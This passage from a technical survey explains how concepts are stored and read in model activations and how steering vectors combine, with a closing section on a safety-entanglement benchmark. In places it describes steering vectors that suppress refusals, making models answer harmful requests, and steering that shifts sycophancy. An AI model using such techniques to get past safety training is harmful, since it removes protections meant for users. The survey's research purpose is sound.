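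Without stability, embeddings can be far from a sum of parts. Uselis and colleagues constructed arrangements in which linear probes classify every combination perfectly, even though a sum of parts explains as little as 32% of the variation between embeddings. In some of these arrangements, many points lie so close to a boundary that a tiny change to the embedding would change the probe's answer.

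### How the proof works

If the photograph of the dog outdoors is left out of training, the dog indoors is the only dog in the training set. The maximum-margin boundary must then lie halfway between that dog and the nearest point on the line joining the two cats. Each of the four photographs is the only example of its animal in one of the training sets, and stability requires the same boundary for every set, so all four must lie at the same distance from it. The probe's score for "dog" therefore depends only on the animal, and by the same argument the score for "outdoors" depends only on the place.

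If the shortest line from the cats to the lone dog indoors started partway between the two cats, the score for "outdoors" would fall along it. When the cat indoors is the lone cat, the score can only rise or stay the same along the shortest line from that cat to the dogs. Stability makes these two lines the same vector, so the score cannot change along either, and each line must connect a cat and a dog in the same place. The same holds outdoors, so changing cat to dog always adds the same vector. Since this vector does not change the score for "outdoors", it must be perpendicular to the vector that changes the place.

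A separate result shows that an embedding needs at least k dimensions for linear probes to read k concepts correctly in every combination. For example, three two-valued concepts have eight combinations and need one boundary each, but three lines divide a plane into at most seven regions. The minimum does not depend on how many values each concept has, since even a hundred shades of grey can lie along one line.

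### Image models fit the theorem partly

Uselis and colleagues looked for this geometry in three families of image models. CLIP and SigLIP learn to match pictures with text, while DINO learns from pictures alone. They used three sets of images that systematically vary several concepts, including dSprites, which varies the shape, size, colour, orientation and position of simple figures. They estimated the vector for "red" by averaging the embeddings of all the red images, and did the same for every other value.

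Sums of these vectors explained 40–60% of the variation (R²) in the part of the embedding that the probes read, compared with 12–42% for a random baseline. Each model did better than the baseline but fell far short of the theorem's ideal. In such a model, the average vector for turning a blue square red would only approximate the change that any particular blue square needs.

The evidence for perpendicular directions looks better. The average absolute cosine similarity between vectors for different concepts was about 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 in an untrained model and 0.53 to 0.55 between values of the same concept. The pattern was weaker on ImageNet-AO, a set of pictures with adjective-noun captions, where the average for one CLIP model was 0.07 between adjectives and nouns and 0.10 between different nouns. The low figure between adjectives and nouns may therefore be due more to the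 space having many dimensions than to the model separating concepts.

The theorem suggests that models closer to the ideal should handle new combinations better. Uselis and colleagues trained probes on 10% of the combinations and tested them on others. Models with a higher R² were more accurate, and this held for training shares from 0.1% to 99.9%. Like Chalmers's test sentences, these combinations were new only to the second stage, here the probes, since the image model might have seen similar ones during its own training. A follow-up made this less likely by using images of animals in unusual settings that were released after CLIP. It also replaced the trained probes with CLIP-style text embeddings, and the correlation still appeared. However, this is a correlation between models, and better training in general could improve both the geometry and the accuracy.

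### Binding, context and intervention

The theorem treats a picture as a list of concept values and leaves out how the concepts relate. Uselis and colleagues illustrate their question with a cat on a person and, more unusually, a person on a cat. A probe for "person" should work on both pictures, but the theorem doesn't require the model to represent who is on top.

A researcher could include roles by treating the user's mood and the assistant's mood as two separate concepts. The theorem would then require perpendicular directions for the two moods, so an anger vector learned from users would have no effect on the assistant's mood. The more closely a model met the theorem's requirements for these concepts, the less its anger vectors would transfer between roles.

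The theorem also assumes that the representation of an input depends on that input alone. In a language model, the activation for a word also depends on the text before it. We could count the whole text as the input, but then everything in the text that affects the activation would have to be one of the listed concepts or have no effect on the probes' outputs. The survey did not test whether language models' activations meet this condition.

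The theorem is about reading concepts, not changing them. In a model that fitted it exactly, adding the vector from cat to dog would turn the embedding of a cat indoors into that of a dog indoors, and every probe would give the correct output. But steering is usually applied in the middle of a language model, before many more nonlinear steps. Uselis and colleagues count everything before the final linear readout as part of the encoder, so a network could store concepts in some other form in its middle layers and have the required geometry only at the end. Even where two directions are perpendicular, only experiments can show whether they steer well together.

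### Stored linearly but not readable linearly

The minimum of k dimensions is hard to reconcile with superposition. A model with 4,096 numbers per activation could hold at most 4,096 concepts if linear probes had to read every possible combination. Superposition lets a model exceed this limit because few concepts are active at a time, but linear probes may then be unable to read all the concepts.

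*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) separates two claims that researchers often treat as one. *Linear representation* means additive storage. *Linear accessibility* means that every concept has a linear probe that recovers its strength to within a small error.

Suppose an activation has two numbers and stores three concepts, of which at most two are active in any text:

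anger = (1, 0), French = (0, 1), law = (−1, −1)

An angry legal letter has the activation (1, 0) + (−1, −1) = (0, −1). If strengths cannot be negative, no other pair of concepts produces this activation, so we can work out which concepts are present. But no linear probe can output 1 for anger and 0 for the other two concepts, because the three vectors add up to zero and the probe's outputs for them must too. The model stores all three concepts linearly, and recovering them takes a nonlinear step, in which we try each pair and keep the one that fits.

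Concepts can be accessible even if their vectors are not perpendicular to each other. Garg and colleagues show that accessibility depends on each probe being nearly perpendicular to the vectors of the other concepts, as with unbinding vectors. In the slanted arrangement of photographs, the probe 2x − 3y gives 0 for both cats and 8 for both dogs, although the vectors for dog and outdoors overlap. A good probe therefore exists, but training on three photographs may not find it. Garg and colleagues also construct an extreme case in which all the concept vectors point in nearly the same direction, yet linear probes can still read every concept. This becomes impossible if the concept vectors and probes all have lengths close to 1 and the permitted error is small.

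### A million concepts

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, use these results to estimate how many dimensions a model would need for m = 1,000,000 concepts with k = 100 active at once. With natural logarithms, the formulas are:

nonlinear recovery: k × ln(m/k) = 100 × 9.21 ≈ 920

linear recovery: (k²/ln k) × ln(m/k) = (10,000/4.61) × 9.21 ≈ 20,000

A typical activation with 4,096 numbers would be large enough for nonlinear recovery but far too small for linear probes.

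The linear figure grows roughly with the square of k because every other active concept can disturb a probe's reading. In the worst case, the disturbances from 100 active concepts all push the reading in the same direction, so each can be only about a hundredth of the permitted error. Reducing the overlap between random directions by a factor of 100 takes about 10,000 times as many dimensions. In a typical text, the disturbances would partly cancel out, so probes that only have to work most of the time could need far fewer dimensions.

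Both totals are also uncertain. The formulas describe how the requirements grow but leave out constant factors, which Barin-Pacela and colleagues in effect set to 1. In their own simulations, nonlinear recovery began to work at a factor of about 2, which would raise 920 to about 1,840. The linear total is less certain still, because Garg and colleagues prove their lower bound only for permitted errors above k^(3/2) × √5/√m, or about 2.2 here. Strengths run from −1 to 1, so even a probe that always answered zero would never be off by more than 1. The proof therefore does not cover this example. Garg and colleagues focused mainly on much smaller numbers of active concepts, on the order of ln m, which is about 14 for a million concepts. With 10 active concepts the proof does apply, and the formulas give about 115 dimensions for nonlinear recovery and 500 for linear. How many more dimensions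 linear probes need in a real model depends heavily on the number of concepts active at once, and that number is unknown.

### Combinations left out of training

The toy model with three concepts also shows how a probe's training data can cause it to miss a concept in a new combination. Suppose a researcher trains a probe for anger on angry French texts, at (1, 1), and French legal texts, at (−1, 0). The maximum-margin probe classifies a text as angry if 2x + y is more than 0.5. For the angry legal letter, at (0, −1), 2x + y is −1, so the probe misses the anger. The difference in means, (1, 1) − (−1, 0) = (2, 1), has the same flaw because it equals anger minus law. Steering with it would make a text angrier but also less legal.

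Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran a larger version with artificial data. They drew a random vector for each of between 50 and 10,000 concepts, made a few concepts active in each example, and added up their vectors. The task was to decide whether the strength of one target concept was above 0.5. The target appeared only with concepts from the first half of the list in training, and only with concepts from the second half in the test. A method that relied on the concepts that appeared with the target could therefore do well in training but would fail in the test.

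They compared linear probes with two ways of breaking an activation into concepts. A sparse autoencoder does this in one pass through a trained network. *Sparse coding* runs a new search for each activation to find a few directions that add up to it, much as we tried pairs of concepts for the legal letter. Given the true concept vectors, sparse coding was about 97% accurate on the new combinations at every size, so the activations did contain the information. When sparse coding had to learn the directions from data, it reached 92% with up to 500 concepts, compared with 83% for linear probes, but it fell behind the probes when there were many more concepts. Guessing would have given about 50%, so the probes became less reliable but still beat guessing.

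Sparse autoencoders had no consistent advantage over linear probes. The problem could have been the directions they learned or the one-pass network that picks directions for each activation. To test this, the researchers kept each autoencoder's directions but replaced its one-pass network with sparse coding. Accuracy hardly improved, which suggests that the directions were the problem. The cosine similarity between learned and true directions ranged from 0.33 to 0.93, depending on the type of autoencoder. A unit vector with a similarity of 0.33 would make a poor steering vector, because its component perpendicular to the true direction has a length of about 0.94. The one-pass networks were also flawed, and two types activated about 90% of all directions for every example. In a test with 100 concepts, more training data greatly helped sparse coding but did not help the autoencoders catch up.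 With 5,000 concepts, sparse coding also learned mostly wrong directions.

These failures come from data that the researchers built to be linear and crowded. Their tests on real language models used ordinary text classification, with no held-out combinations. In Gemma-2-2B, sparse coding averaged 95.8%, linear probes 95.6% and a sparse autoencoder 94.6%. The order matches the smaller simulations, but the gaps are slight. Barin-Pacela and colleagues note that no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts in natural text, so it is unclear how often probes and autoencoders fail in this way on language models.

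A failed probe is also weak evidence against steering. Adding a concept's vector to an activation requires only that the model store the concept linearly, even if a linear probe can't read it. But a researcher still has to find the right vector, and the usual methods for finding it rely on the same limited combinations of concepts.

### Concepts with more than one dimension

The theorem of Uselis and colleagues does not restrict how the values within a concept are arranged, so it allows concepts such as the weekdays, which form a circle. In their survey, size and vertical position were close to straight lines, while orientation followed a curve in two dimensions. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues found circles, lines and clusters for different concepts of time in language models (*Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, 2025). *Sky sphere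 representation in language models* (2026) reports a sphere, which it describes as the first curved representation that does not break down into one-dimensional ones.

There is good evidence that such shapes exist, but it is less clear what they do. For example, months form a circle in many models. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces this circle to a regularity in text, where how often two months appear together depends only on the time between them. The paper proves that this regularity produces the circle in word embedding models. A model could therefore have the circle because of the statistics of language, even if it never uses the circle to calculate.

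Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B answers questions about months by adding ordinary numbers, although it could in principle rotate around the circle. Asked which month is six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the activation for "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". The same 28 neurons did the addition for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers.

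Feucht and colleagues give one of the clearer examples of a reusable part. They trained probes on plain sums and used them to steer the model's answers about months, weekdays and hours towards chosen values. The probes worked on all three, though they needed ten times the normal strength. A researcher who had looked only at the circle of months would have steered along the wrong structure.

The evidence for the circle of weekdays has also weakened. Engels and colleagues had found that phrases such as "early morning" shift a day's activation towards the previous day, which suggested that the points between two days might represent the time of day. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced this effect in Llama-3.1-8B, but the shifts were at most 6.3°, compared with 44–60° between neighbouring days. Phrases about the weather caused shifts of similar size. Steering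 the model halfway from one day to the next changed the hour it predicted by less than 0.02 hours, whereas steering it by the same amount along a direction outside the circle changed the prediction by one to two hours.

Points between days do not seem to represent uncertainty either. When a text made it less clear which of two days it meant, the activation moved towards the centre of the circle instead of around it. When Gupta and colleagues steered around the circle in an early layer, the model's behaviour changed little near each day and quickly between days. Others had seen a smooth change because they steered near the end of the model, where an activation translates almost directly into word probabilities. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle. Weekdays are themselves separate, though, so a continuous concept such as colour may behave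 differently.

The same experiments offer some support for additive storage. Gupta and colleagues took thousands of web passages ending in a weekday and swapped in each of the other six days. Changing the passage mostly shifted all seven activations together and left their arrangement much the same. Subtracting this shared shift reduced each day's typical scatter from 0.65 to 0.23 of the circle's radius. The difference between Monday and Tuesday is therefore roughly the same vector in many contexts, even though the days do not lie on a line.

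The vector for "one day later", by contrast, depends on the starting day. If the days are evenly spaced around the circle, each step turns this vector by about 51°, so the vector from Monday to Tuesday points 154° away from the one from Thursday to Friday. Adding the Monday-to-Tuesday vector to Thursday would move it almost directly away from Friday. Ablation has a similar problem, because removing the direction from the centre of the circle to Monday leaves one dimension of the circle, along which all seven days still have different values. If a safety-relevant concept had this shape, removing one direction could leave all of its values readable.

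## What happens when two steering vectors are added together?

A model steered towards two behaviours at once often shows less of each than when it is steered towards that behaviour alone. The angle between the two vectors explains part of this loss, and a short calculation gives the size of that part. The calculation leaves out effects added by later layers, so researchers have to measure the combined result. Their measurements disagree, partly because they test different traits and use different metrics.

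### The algebra of interference

Let v and w be steering vectors of length 1 with an angle θ between them, and steer with

h' = h + α₁v + α₂w

Since v · v = 1 and w · v = cos θ, the reading along v changes by

α₁ + α₂ cos θ

and the reading along w changes by α₂ + α₁ cos θ. Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026), in *ORBIT*, measured the cosines between vectors for five conversational tones at layer 14 of Llama-3.2-3B. Casual and empathetic had a cosine of 0.46, while concise and expert had a cosine of −0.45. At a strength of 4 for each vector, the readings change by:

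casual and empathetic: 4 + 4 × 0.46 = 5.84

concise and expert: 4 + 4 × (−0.45) = 2.2

The first pair overshoots the intended shift by almost half, and the second falls short by almost half. A developer who knows the cosine can raise both readings by exactly 4 by setting each strength to 4/(1 + cos θ), which is 2.74 for the first pair and 7.27 for the second. The sum of the two vectors then has a length of 4.7 for the first pair and 7.6 for the second, compared with 5.7 for a perpendicular pair. Longer added vectors do more damage, as Raj found, so steering toward opposed concepts will probably reduce fluency more. The number of cosines to track also grows quickly with the number of vectors, and ten vectors have 45 between them.

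Raw steering vectors differ in length too. Among five personality traits in the same model, Ghasemi and colleagues found that the longest vector at layer 7 was 2.8 times as long as the shortest. Suppose a developer added two vectors with lengths of 2.8 and 1 and a cosine of −0.45, without rescaling them. The reading along the shorter vector would change by 1 − 2.8 × 0.45 = −0.26, so the model would move slightly away from that vector's trait.

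The overlap may also come from a component that neither vector should contain. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (Hiramatsu, Atarashi et al., 2026) treats an ordinary difference-in-means vector as a mixture and uses a sparse autoencoder to separate its components. It reports, for instance, that a vector for unsafe replies contained components related to refusing. Suppose a politeness vector is 0.8 politeness plus 0.6 length, and an expertise vector is 0.8 expertise plus 0.6 length, with all three components perpendicular. The two vectors have a cosine of 0.36. Adding both at strength 4 moves the activation by 3.2 along politeness, 3.2 along expertise and 4.8 along length, so the largest shift is in a property that neither vector was meant to change. If the expertise vector contained −0.6 length instead, the cosine would be −0.36, but the two length shifts would cancel and politeness and expertise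 would still get 3.2 each, so a negative cosine is not always a problem.

### Perpendicular vectors can still interfere

When the cosine is 0, the formula predicts no interference, but it describes only the layer where the researcher adds the vectors. Later layers are nonlinear, and they apply thresholds as well as rescaling activations. Suppose a neuron in a later layer outputs max(0, a + b − 5), where a and b are the readings along v and w, and both readings start at zero. Adding 4 along v leaves the output at 0, and so does adding 4 along w, but adding both gives an output of 3. Together, the two additions activate a neuron that neither activates alone, and that neuron then adds its own vector to the residual stream. The theorem of Uselis and colleagues does not rule this out, because it is about reading concepts, not steering.

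In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) steered Llama 2 7B Chat along two almost perpendicular vectors (cosine 0.028), one for wealth-seeking and one for myopia, a preference for short-term reward. The model answered multiple-choice questions, and its score was the difference in log-odds between the two answers. The wealth-seeking vector moved the score over a range of 1.93 when they steered against myopia, but only 1.20, more than a third less, when they steered towards it. If the two effects simply added in log-odds, the range would have been the same in both cases.

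### Overlap that reflects meaning

Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) found in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* that much of the overlap between concept directions follows meaning. If directions overlapped because the network had run out of room, as superposition suggests, any two concepts might collide. The researchers studied the starting vectors that Gemma 3 models look up for each token. For each of 28 scales, such as kind–cruel and foolish–wise, they averaged the differences between ten pairs of opposites to get a direction. Many of these directions were nearly perpendicular, but a large share had cosines between 0.1 and 0.3. The more similarly people rated 301 words on two scales, the more the directions for those scales tended to overlap, with a correlation of 0.76.

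To measure side effects, they moved a word such as "winter" towards "beautiful" by adding a vector about a third as long as the word's own, then rescaled the result to the word's original length. They then asked the model whether it associated "winter" more with "kind" or "cruel", and repeated this for every word and every pair of scales. The average side effect grew in proportion to the cosine between the two directions. In the model with 1 billion parameters, it was about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned pairs. The effects were smaller but still clear in the models with 12 billion and 27 billion parameters, and Llama and Qwen models showed a similar but weaker pattern.

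This is good evidence for the algebra, because the proportional relationship held after the altered word had passed through all the network's nonlinear steps. But the relationship is an average over hundreds of words, which can hide large deviations in individual cases. Kozlowski and colleagues also moved only one word along one direction before the first layer, whereas combined steering adds several vectors in the middle of the network, usually at many tokens.

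A standard transformation shrinks the overlap by making the directions closer to perpendicular. This reduces side effects, but in their results it also lowered the correlation between the model's word positions and human ratings by about 20%. If part of what a model represents as kindness is also part of what it represents as softness, removing all the softness from a kindness vector slightly changes the concept it represents.

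### Why experiments on combined steering disagree

Van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024) made the first systematic attempt to add steering vectors, in *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours*. They could steer Llama 2 on a skill as broad as coding about as well as on Python alone, but summing vectors for several behaviours into one was "largely unsuccessful" (quoted in Ghasemi and colleagues). Two studies from 2026 have since reached nearly opposite conclusions about plain addition.

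In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) tested vectors for 36 writing styles, including formal tone, rhetorical questions and archaic language. A judge model scored how strongly each reply showed a style, from 0 to 100. With one vector, the average score was about 72 in Llama-3.1-8B and 76 in Qwen2.5-7B. With two, it fell by 16 to 40 points, depending on the model and how the vectors were combined. When they used up to four vectors on emails and summaries, the scores kept falling, and with four, most methods on average no longer expressed the styles at all. Not all of this further decline comes from combining vectors, because the task also changed.

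Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*. They combined a vector that changes the language of the reply with one that shortens the reply, one that suppresses refusals, or both, and added each vector at a layer that suited it. In all four models, the language and refusal-suppression vectors together scored better on average than equivalent written instructions. The language and brevity vectors together generally scored worse than instructions. All three vectors together scored better than instructions in every model, though results varied more between languages.

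| | Subbiah and colleagues | Kang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B and 70B, Qwen2.5-14B and 32B |
| Traits | Writing styles | Language, brevity, refusal suppression |
| Layers in Llama-3.1-8B | 16 and 20 | 6 for language, 14 for the others |
| Choice of strength | Strongest style with coherence of at least 75 | Best joint score for effect and relevance |
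| Comparison | One vector alone | Written instructions |

The last row explains much of the disagreement. Safety-trained models often refuse harmful requests even when the prompt tells them not to, so instructions are a weak baseline for that trait. Kang and colleagues also combine their measures with a harmonic mean, which drops sharply when any one score is low. If instructions scored 0.9 for language, 0.9 for relevance and 0.1 for compliance, their harmonic mean would be only 0.25, while steering that scored 0.6 on all three would get 0.6. Models follow a request to answer briefly in German quite well, and there steering did worse than instructions. The difference between the two results may therefore reflect how well models follow the instructions more than how well the vectors combine.

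Strength probably matters as well. Subbiah and colleagues generally tuned each vector to give as much style as possible before coherence fell below 75, which left little room for a second one. When they added two vectors at full strength, coherence dropped to between 37 and 56. Their most coherent method scales the vectors to length 1 and averages them, so each of two vectors gets half of the total strength and each of four gets a quarter. This explains why the text became more coherent and the styles faded as they added vectors. The experiment shows that a model can take only a limited amount of steering before it loses coherence, but not how much of the loss comes from overlap between the directions.

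The studies also combined different kinds of traits. A model can answer in German without changing whether it refuses, but archaic language and modern slang call for different words. In Qwen2.5-32B, adding the refusal-suppressing vector to language steering lowered the score only in German and Russian. Subbiah and colleagues tested styles that all affect wording or layout, so they are more likely to conflict.

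It is less clear that using separate layers helps. Kang and colleagues attribute much of their success to it, but they did not compare it with adding the same two vectors at one layer. Subbiah and colleagues found that separate layers gave less coherent text than averaging the vectors at a single layer. However, their layers were at most four apart, whereas Kang and colleagues used layers 6 and 14 in the same Llama model.

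Kang and colleagues also suggest that nearly perpendicular vectors combine better, since language and brevity overlapped slightly and were the less successful pair. But the overlap appeared mainly in late layers, while they added both vectors in the first half of the network. The overlap was also larger for languages that need more tokens, so it may partly reflect the length of the text. Their evidence fits the idea but is too limited to establish it, and the wealth-seeking and myopia vectors show that a small cosine does not guarantee that two vectors will combine well.

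### Removing the overlap

The simplest remedy, and one of those that Subbiah and colleagues tried, is to subtract from w the part that lies along v:

w' = w − (w · v)v

Steering with 4v + 4w' then changes the reading along v by exactly 4, but it changes the reading along w by 4 cos θ + 4(1 − cos²θ). For the concise and expert tones, with a cosine of −0.45, that is −1.8 + 3.19 = 1.39, which is less than the 2.2 from plain addition. The order matters because the first trait gets its full change while the second gets a smaller one. In practice, this method gave the strongest styles of any method in Llama, but its coherence score was only 56 in Llama and 37 in Qwen.

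Ogasawara and colleagues combine two ideas, the first of which is to set each activation's reading to a target value instead of shifting it by a fixed amount. In the toy model of politeness, the average reading was 7.8 for polite prompts and 2.8 for blunt ones, so a strength of +1 would set every reading to 7.8, −1 would set it to 2.8, and 0 would set it halfway between. At +1, an activation that is already polite barely moves. But if two traits overlap, setting the reading for the second also changes the reading for the first.

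The second idea solves this by changing the coordinates. Any activation is a sum

h = r + z₁v + z₂w

where r is perpendicular to both vectors. The method sets z₁ and z₂ to the desired values and leaves r alone, so the order no longer matters. Reading z₁ takes what Smolensky's scheme calls an unbinding vector, which ignores w. This protects both traits only if later layers also read them that way. If they use plain dot products, setting both coordinates to 4 for a pair with a cosine of 0.46 still produces readings of 5.84.

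To measure how much one trait disturbed another, Ogasawara and colleagues varied the strength of one and calculated the standard deviation of the other's score. For the five pairs with the most overlap, whose cosines ran from 0.62 to 0.87, the standard deviation averaged 1.51 with plain addition and 0.83 with the full method. This 45% reduction is useful, but the traits are still far from independent. Setting the readings without changing coordinates gave 0.98 for the trait set first and 0.36 for the trait set last, an average of 0.67. So the change of coordinates made the result independent of order, and most of the improvement came from setting the readings.

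Ogasawara and colleagues give the example of a therapy assistant, which a developer might want to be warm but not sycophantic. Without steering, the model preferred the sycophantic answer 85% of the time and the warm answer 61.5% of the time. Steering against sycophancy alone cut these figures to 46% and 26.5%. Adding a warmth vector in the ordinary way raised warmth only to 30%, and the full method raised it to 43%, with sycophancy at 51.5% in both cases. Even the best combination left the model much less warm than it was without steering. Ogasawara and colleagues note that their training data contained hardly any examples that were warm without being sycophantic, so neither vector came from data that separated the two traits well.

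### Rotating instead of adding

Rotation changes an activation's direction without changing its length, so it should do less damage than adding a long vector. Ghasemi and colleagues first gave each trait its own plane and rotated the activation separately in each. They tested six ways of merging these rotations for empathy and sycophancy in Llama-3.2-3B. On a scale from 0 to 10, empathy rose from 6.75 to at most 7.56, while sycophancy barely changed from 1.94. When they applied one full rotation after the other, the result depended on the order.

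Their own method, ORBIT, makes a single rotation in a space that contains all the planes:

1. It splits the activation into a part inside the shared space and a part outside, and leaves the outside part alone.
2. It checks the reading for each target trait. A negative reading means that the activation points away from the trait, and the trait then gets a weight equal to the size of that reading.
3. It adds up the trait directions with these weights to get one target direction.
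4. It turns the inside part to point in that direction and keeps its length.

Suppose two perpendicular traits have readings of −3 and −4 and nothing else lies in the shared space. The weights are 3 and 4, the part inside the shared space has a length of 5, and the rotation turns (−3, −4) into (3, 4). If no reading is negative, the rotation changes nothing.

With this method, empathy rose to 8.75 and sycophancy to 3.44. Across all pairs of five personality traits in the same model, the average score was 1.76 without steering, 2.50 with plain addition and 4.03 with ORBIT. For pairs of tones, the corresponding scores were much closer together, at 5.06, 5.72 and 5.94. In the opposed pair from the start of this section, concise improved only from 5.75 to 6.38 and expert from 7.50 to 7.69. Averaging the separate rotations did almost as well. With three tones at once, the worst-affected tone scored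 about one point lower than it did without steering, both with ORBIT and with plain addition.

Most of ORBIT's gain came from adding vectors rather than from rotation. Its optional last step, called a boost, adds a vector for each trait with a negative reading. Averaged over pairs of traits in Qwen2.5-7B, the score was 2.13 with no steering, 2.43 with rotation alone and 3.51 with the standard boost. The added vectors may still work better after the rotation and at tokens that need them. Plain addition at its corresponding strength scored only 2.02 and reduced coherence to 46, compared with 82 for ORBIT.

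### Filters in place of vectors

A *conceptor* is a matrix that mostly keeps the directions that are prominent in a concept's activations and shrinks the others. If the average squared size of the activations along some direction is σ, the conceptor multiplies the component along that direction by σ/(σ + c), where c is a constant the researcher chooses. With c = 1, a component keeps 90% of its size if σ = 9 and 20% if σ = 0.25.

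Conceptors have their own versions of AND and NOT. NOT keeps what the original conceptor removes, so if the original keeps 0.2 of a direction, NOT keeps 0.8. If two conceptors keep shares p and q of the same direction, AND keeps 1/(1/p + 1/q − 1). For p = 0.9 and q = 0.2 this is 0.20, so AND mostly keeps what both concepts use. With the same values, "the first AND NOT the second" keeps 0.73. Postmus and Abreu (2024) used such operations to combine steering goals, and *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues, 2026) examined when the operations work.

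They gave Gemma-2-2B four-option questions in which one answer fitted both concepts, one only the first, one only the second and one neither. For politics and sentiment, whose activations share little, AND raised the probability of the "both" answer from 0.26 to 0.32, but the model did not choose that answer more often. For abortion and LGBTQ rights, whose activations share much more, AND raised the probability of the "both" answer from 0.29 to 0.34. AND NOT was more selective. Steering towards abortion and away from LGBTQ rights raised the probability of the abortion-only answer from 0.20 to 0.27 and lowered that of the LGBTQ-only answer from 0.31 to 0.22.

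These shifts are modest and come from each method's best settings. The test of combinations did not include added vectors for comparison. AND works best for related concepts, but a developer may want to combine unrelated ones, such as honesty and brevity. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues trained each conceptor on both ends of a scale, so a sentiment conceptor makes the model attend to sentiment without favouring positive over negative. A developer who wants to steer towards honesty rather than dishonesty would need a separate filter for each end, which is closer to what Postmus and Abreu did.

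### Learning how to combine

Other researchers train a component to resolve the conflicts. K-Steering trains a small classifier to recognise several traits in an activation, then moves the activation in whatever direction raises the classifier's scores for the chosen traits. Luke, in *steering language models in multiple directions*, reported preliminary results in which K-Steering beat plain addition. But Ghasemi and colleagues found that plain addition scored at least as well in all 18 of their combinations of model, dataset and number of traits.

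MAT-STEER learns a gate for each trait that sets how strongly to apply the trait's vector at each token. Its training also encourages the vectors to be perpendicular and the gates to stay mostly closed. Ogasawara and colleagues, who could not fully reproduce the set-up, say its developers reported gains of 8.5 to 12 percentage points on benchmarks for bias, toxicity and truthfulness. In tests by Ghasemi and colleagues, it raised the average score for pairs of personality traits only from 1.42 to 1.51, compared with 3.08 for ORBIT. When they asked for more helpful, more coherent and shorter replies, MAT-STEER made all three qualities worse. As a rival team, they may not have found the best settings for it, but the gap at least suggests that its gains do not carry over easily to new traits.

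A third approach trains a special input token for each behaviour and another token for combining them. The model reads these tokens as part of its prompt, so nobody has to edit its activations. Ghasemi and colleagues say this method needs training for each combination. However, if the combining token had a general meaning, it should also work for pairs that weren't in its training, much as the word "and" does.

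### Combinations that nobody tuned for

A developer with 20 vectors has 190 pairs and 1,140 triples to choose from, so a method that requires separate work for each combination soon becomes impractical. The methods differ a lot in how much of this work they require.

| Method | Preparation | Extra work per token | Combinations tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting coordinates | Vectors and a useful range for each | A few dot products | 7 pairs, plus warmth and sycophancy |
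| ORBIT | Vectors, and a boost strength for each combination | About 1.6 million multiplications for two traits in an 8-billion-parameter model | All pairs and triples of 5 tones and of 5 traits, and 15 other pairs |
| Conceptors | About 30 seconds per concept in Gemma-2-9B | One multiplication by a matrix with millions of entries | 2 pairs |
| K-Steering | Training a classifier for a fixed set of traits | Running the classifier forwards and backwards | Same pairs and triples as ORBIT's main test |
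| MAT-STEER | Training gates for a fixed set of traits | Computing the gates | Sets it had trained on |

The extra work per token is not a serious obstacle. ORBIT adds about 0.02% to the roughly 8 billion multiplications that an 8-billion-parameter model already does for each token. Preparation takes more work, because adding one trait to K-Steering or MAT-STEER requires training again.

The first three methods compute everything except the strengths from one concept at a time, so every pair is a new combination in that sense. But Ghasemi and colleagues adjusted the boost for each combination, and Subbiah and colleagues concluded that strengths may need retuning whenever the number of vectors changes. Ogasawara and colleagues came closer to a real test of new combinations, because they calibrated each vector alone and then used it in pairs, where close to half of the interference disappeared.

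Ghasemi and colleagues also ran every method on pairs of personality traits in Qwen2.5-7B at a default strength of 1, without tuning it for any pair. ORBIT raised the average score from 1.72 to 3.40 and kept coherence at 88.5. Plain addition lowered the score to 1.16 and coherence to 28.5, and K-Steering changed almost nothing. Plain addition might have done better at a lower strength, but a developer would have to find that strength again for each pair.

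## Does changing one safety behaviour leave the others alone?

Steering one safety behaviour usually changes others, even when a developer adds only one vector. Reasoning is mostly unaffected, but sycophancy, moral judgement and political opinions often shift, sometimes in opposite directions in different models. Siu and colleagues call such unintended changes *entanglement*. Their benchmark, SteeringSafety (ICML 2026), measures it with 18 datasets covering nine aspects of safety, which they call perspectives.

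| Perspective | What the tests measure | Steered? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Whether the model answers plainly harmful requests | Yes |
| Explicit bias | Agreement with toxic statements about demographic groups | Yes |
| Implicit bias | Reliance on stereotypes in multiple-choice questions | Yes |
| Intrinsic hallucination | Answers that contradict the text supplied | Yes |
| Extrinsic hallucination | Made-up answers to factual questions | Yes |
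| Social behaviours | Sycophancy, brand bias, posing as human, prolonging chats | No |
| Reasoning | Simple, expert-level and long-document questions | No |
| Epistemic integrity | Common misconceptions, and altering a user's opinion while rephrasing it | No |
| Normative judgement | Everyday moral dilemmas and political opinions | Only in a side experiment |

### How the benchmark works

Siu and colleagues steered Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B towards less bias, less hallucination and less refusal. They did not try to strengthen refusal, partly because the unsteered models already answered fewer than 5% of the harmful requests. They compared five methods:

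- *DIM* computes a difference in means and ablates it at every layer.
- *ACE* does the same at one layer, but moves the reading to the negative average instead of zero.
- *CAA* adds a difference in means from paired answers, but only at the tokens after the user's instruction.
- *PCA* finds the direction along which the activations vary most, which may not be the one that separates the two groups, and adds it at one layer.
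- *LAT* pairs activations at random, finds the main direction of the differences, and adds such directions at several layers.

For each method, they tried a range of layers and, where applicable, strengths, and kept the setting that worked best on validation data. In the standard version of the test, they first discarded any setting that changed the model's next-token probabilities too much on ordinary instructions, so the standard results exclude the most disruptive vectors.

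*Effectiveness* is the share of the possible improvement that steering achieves:

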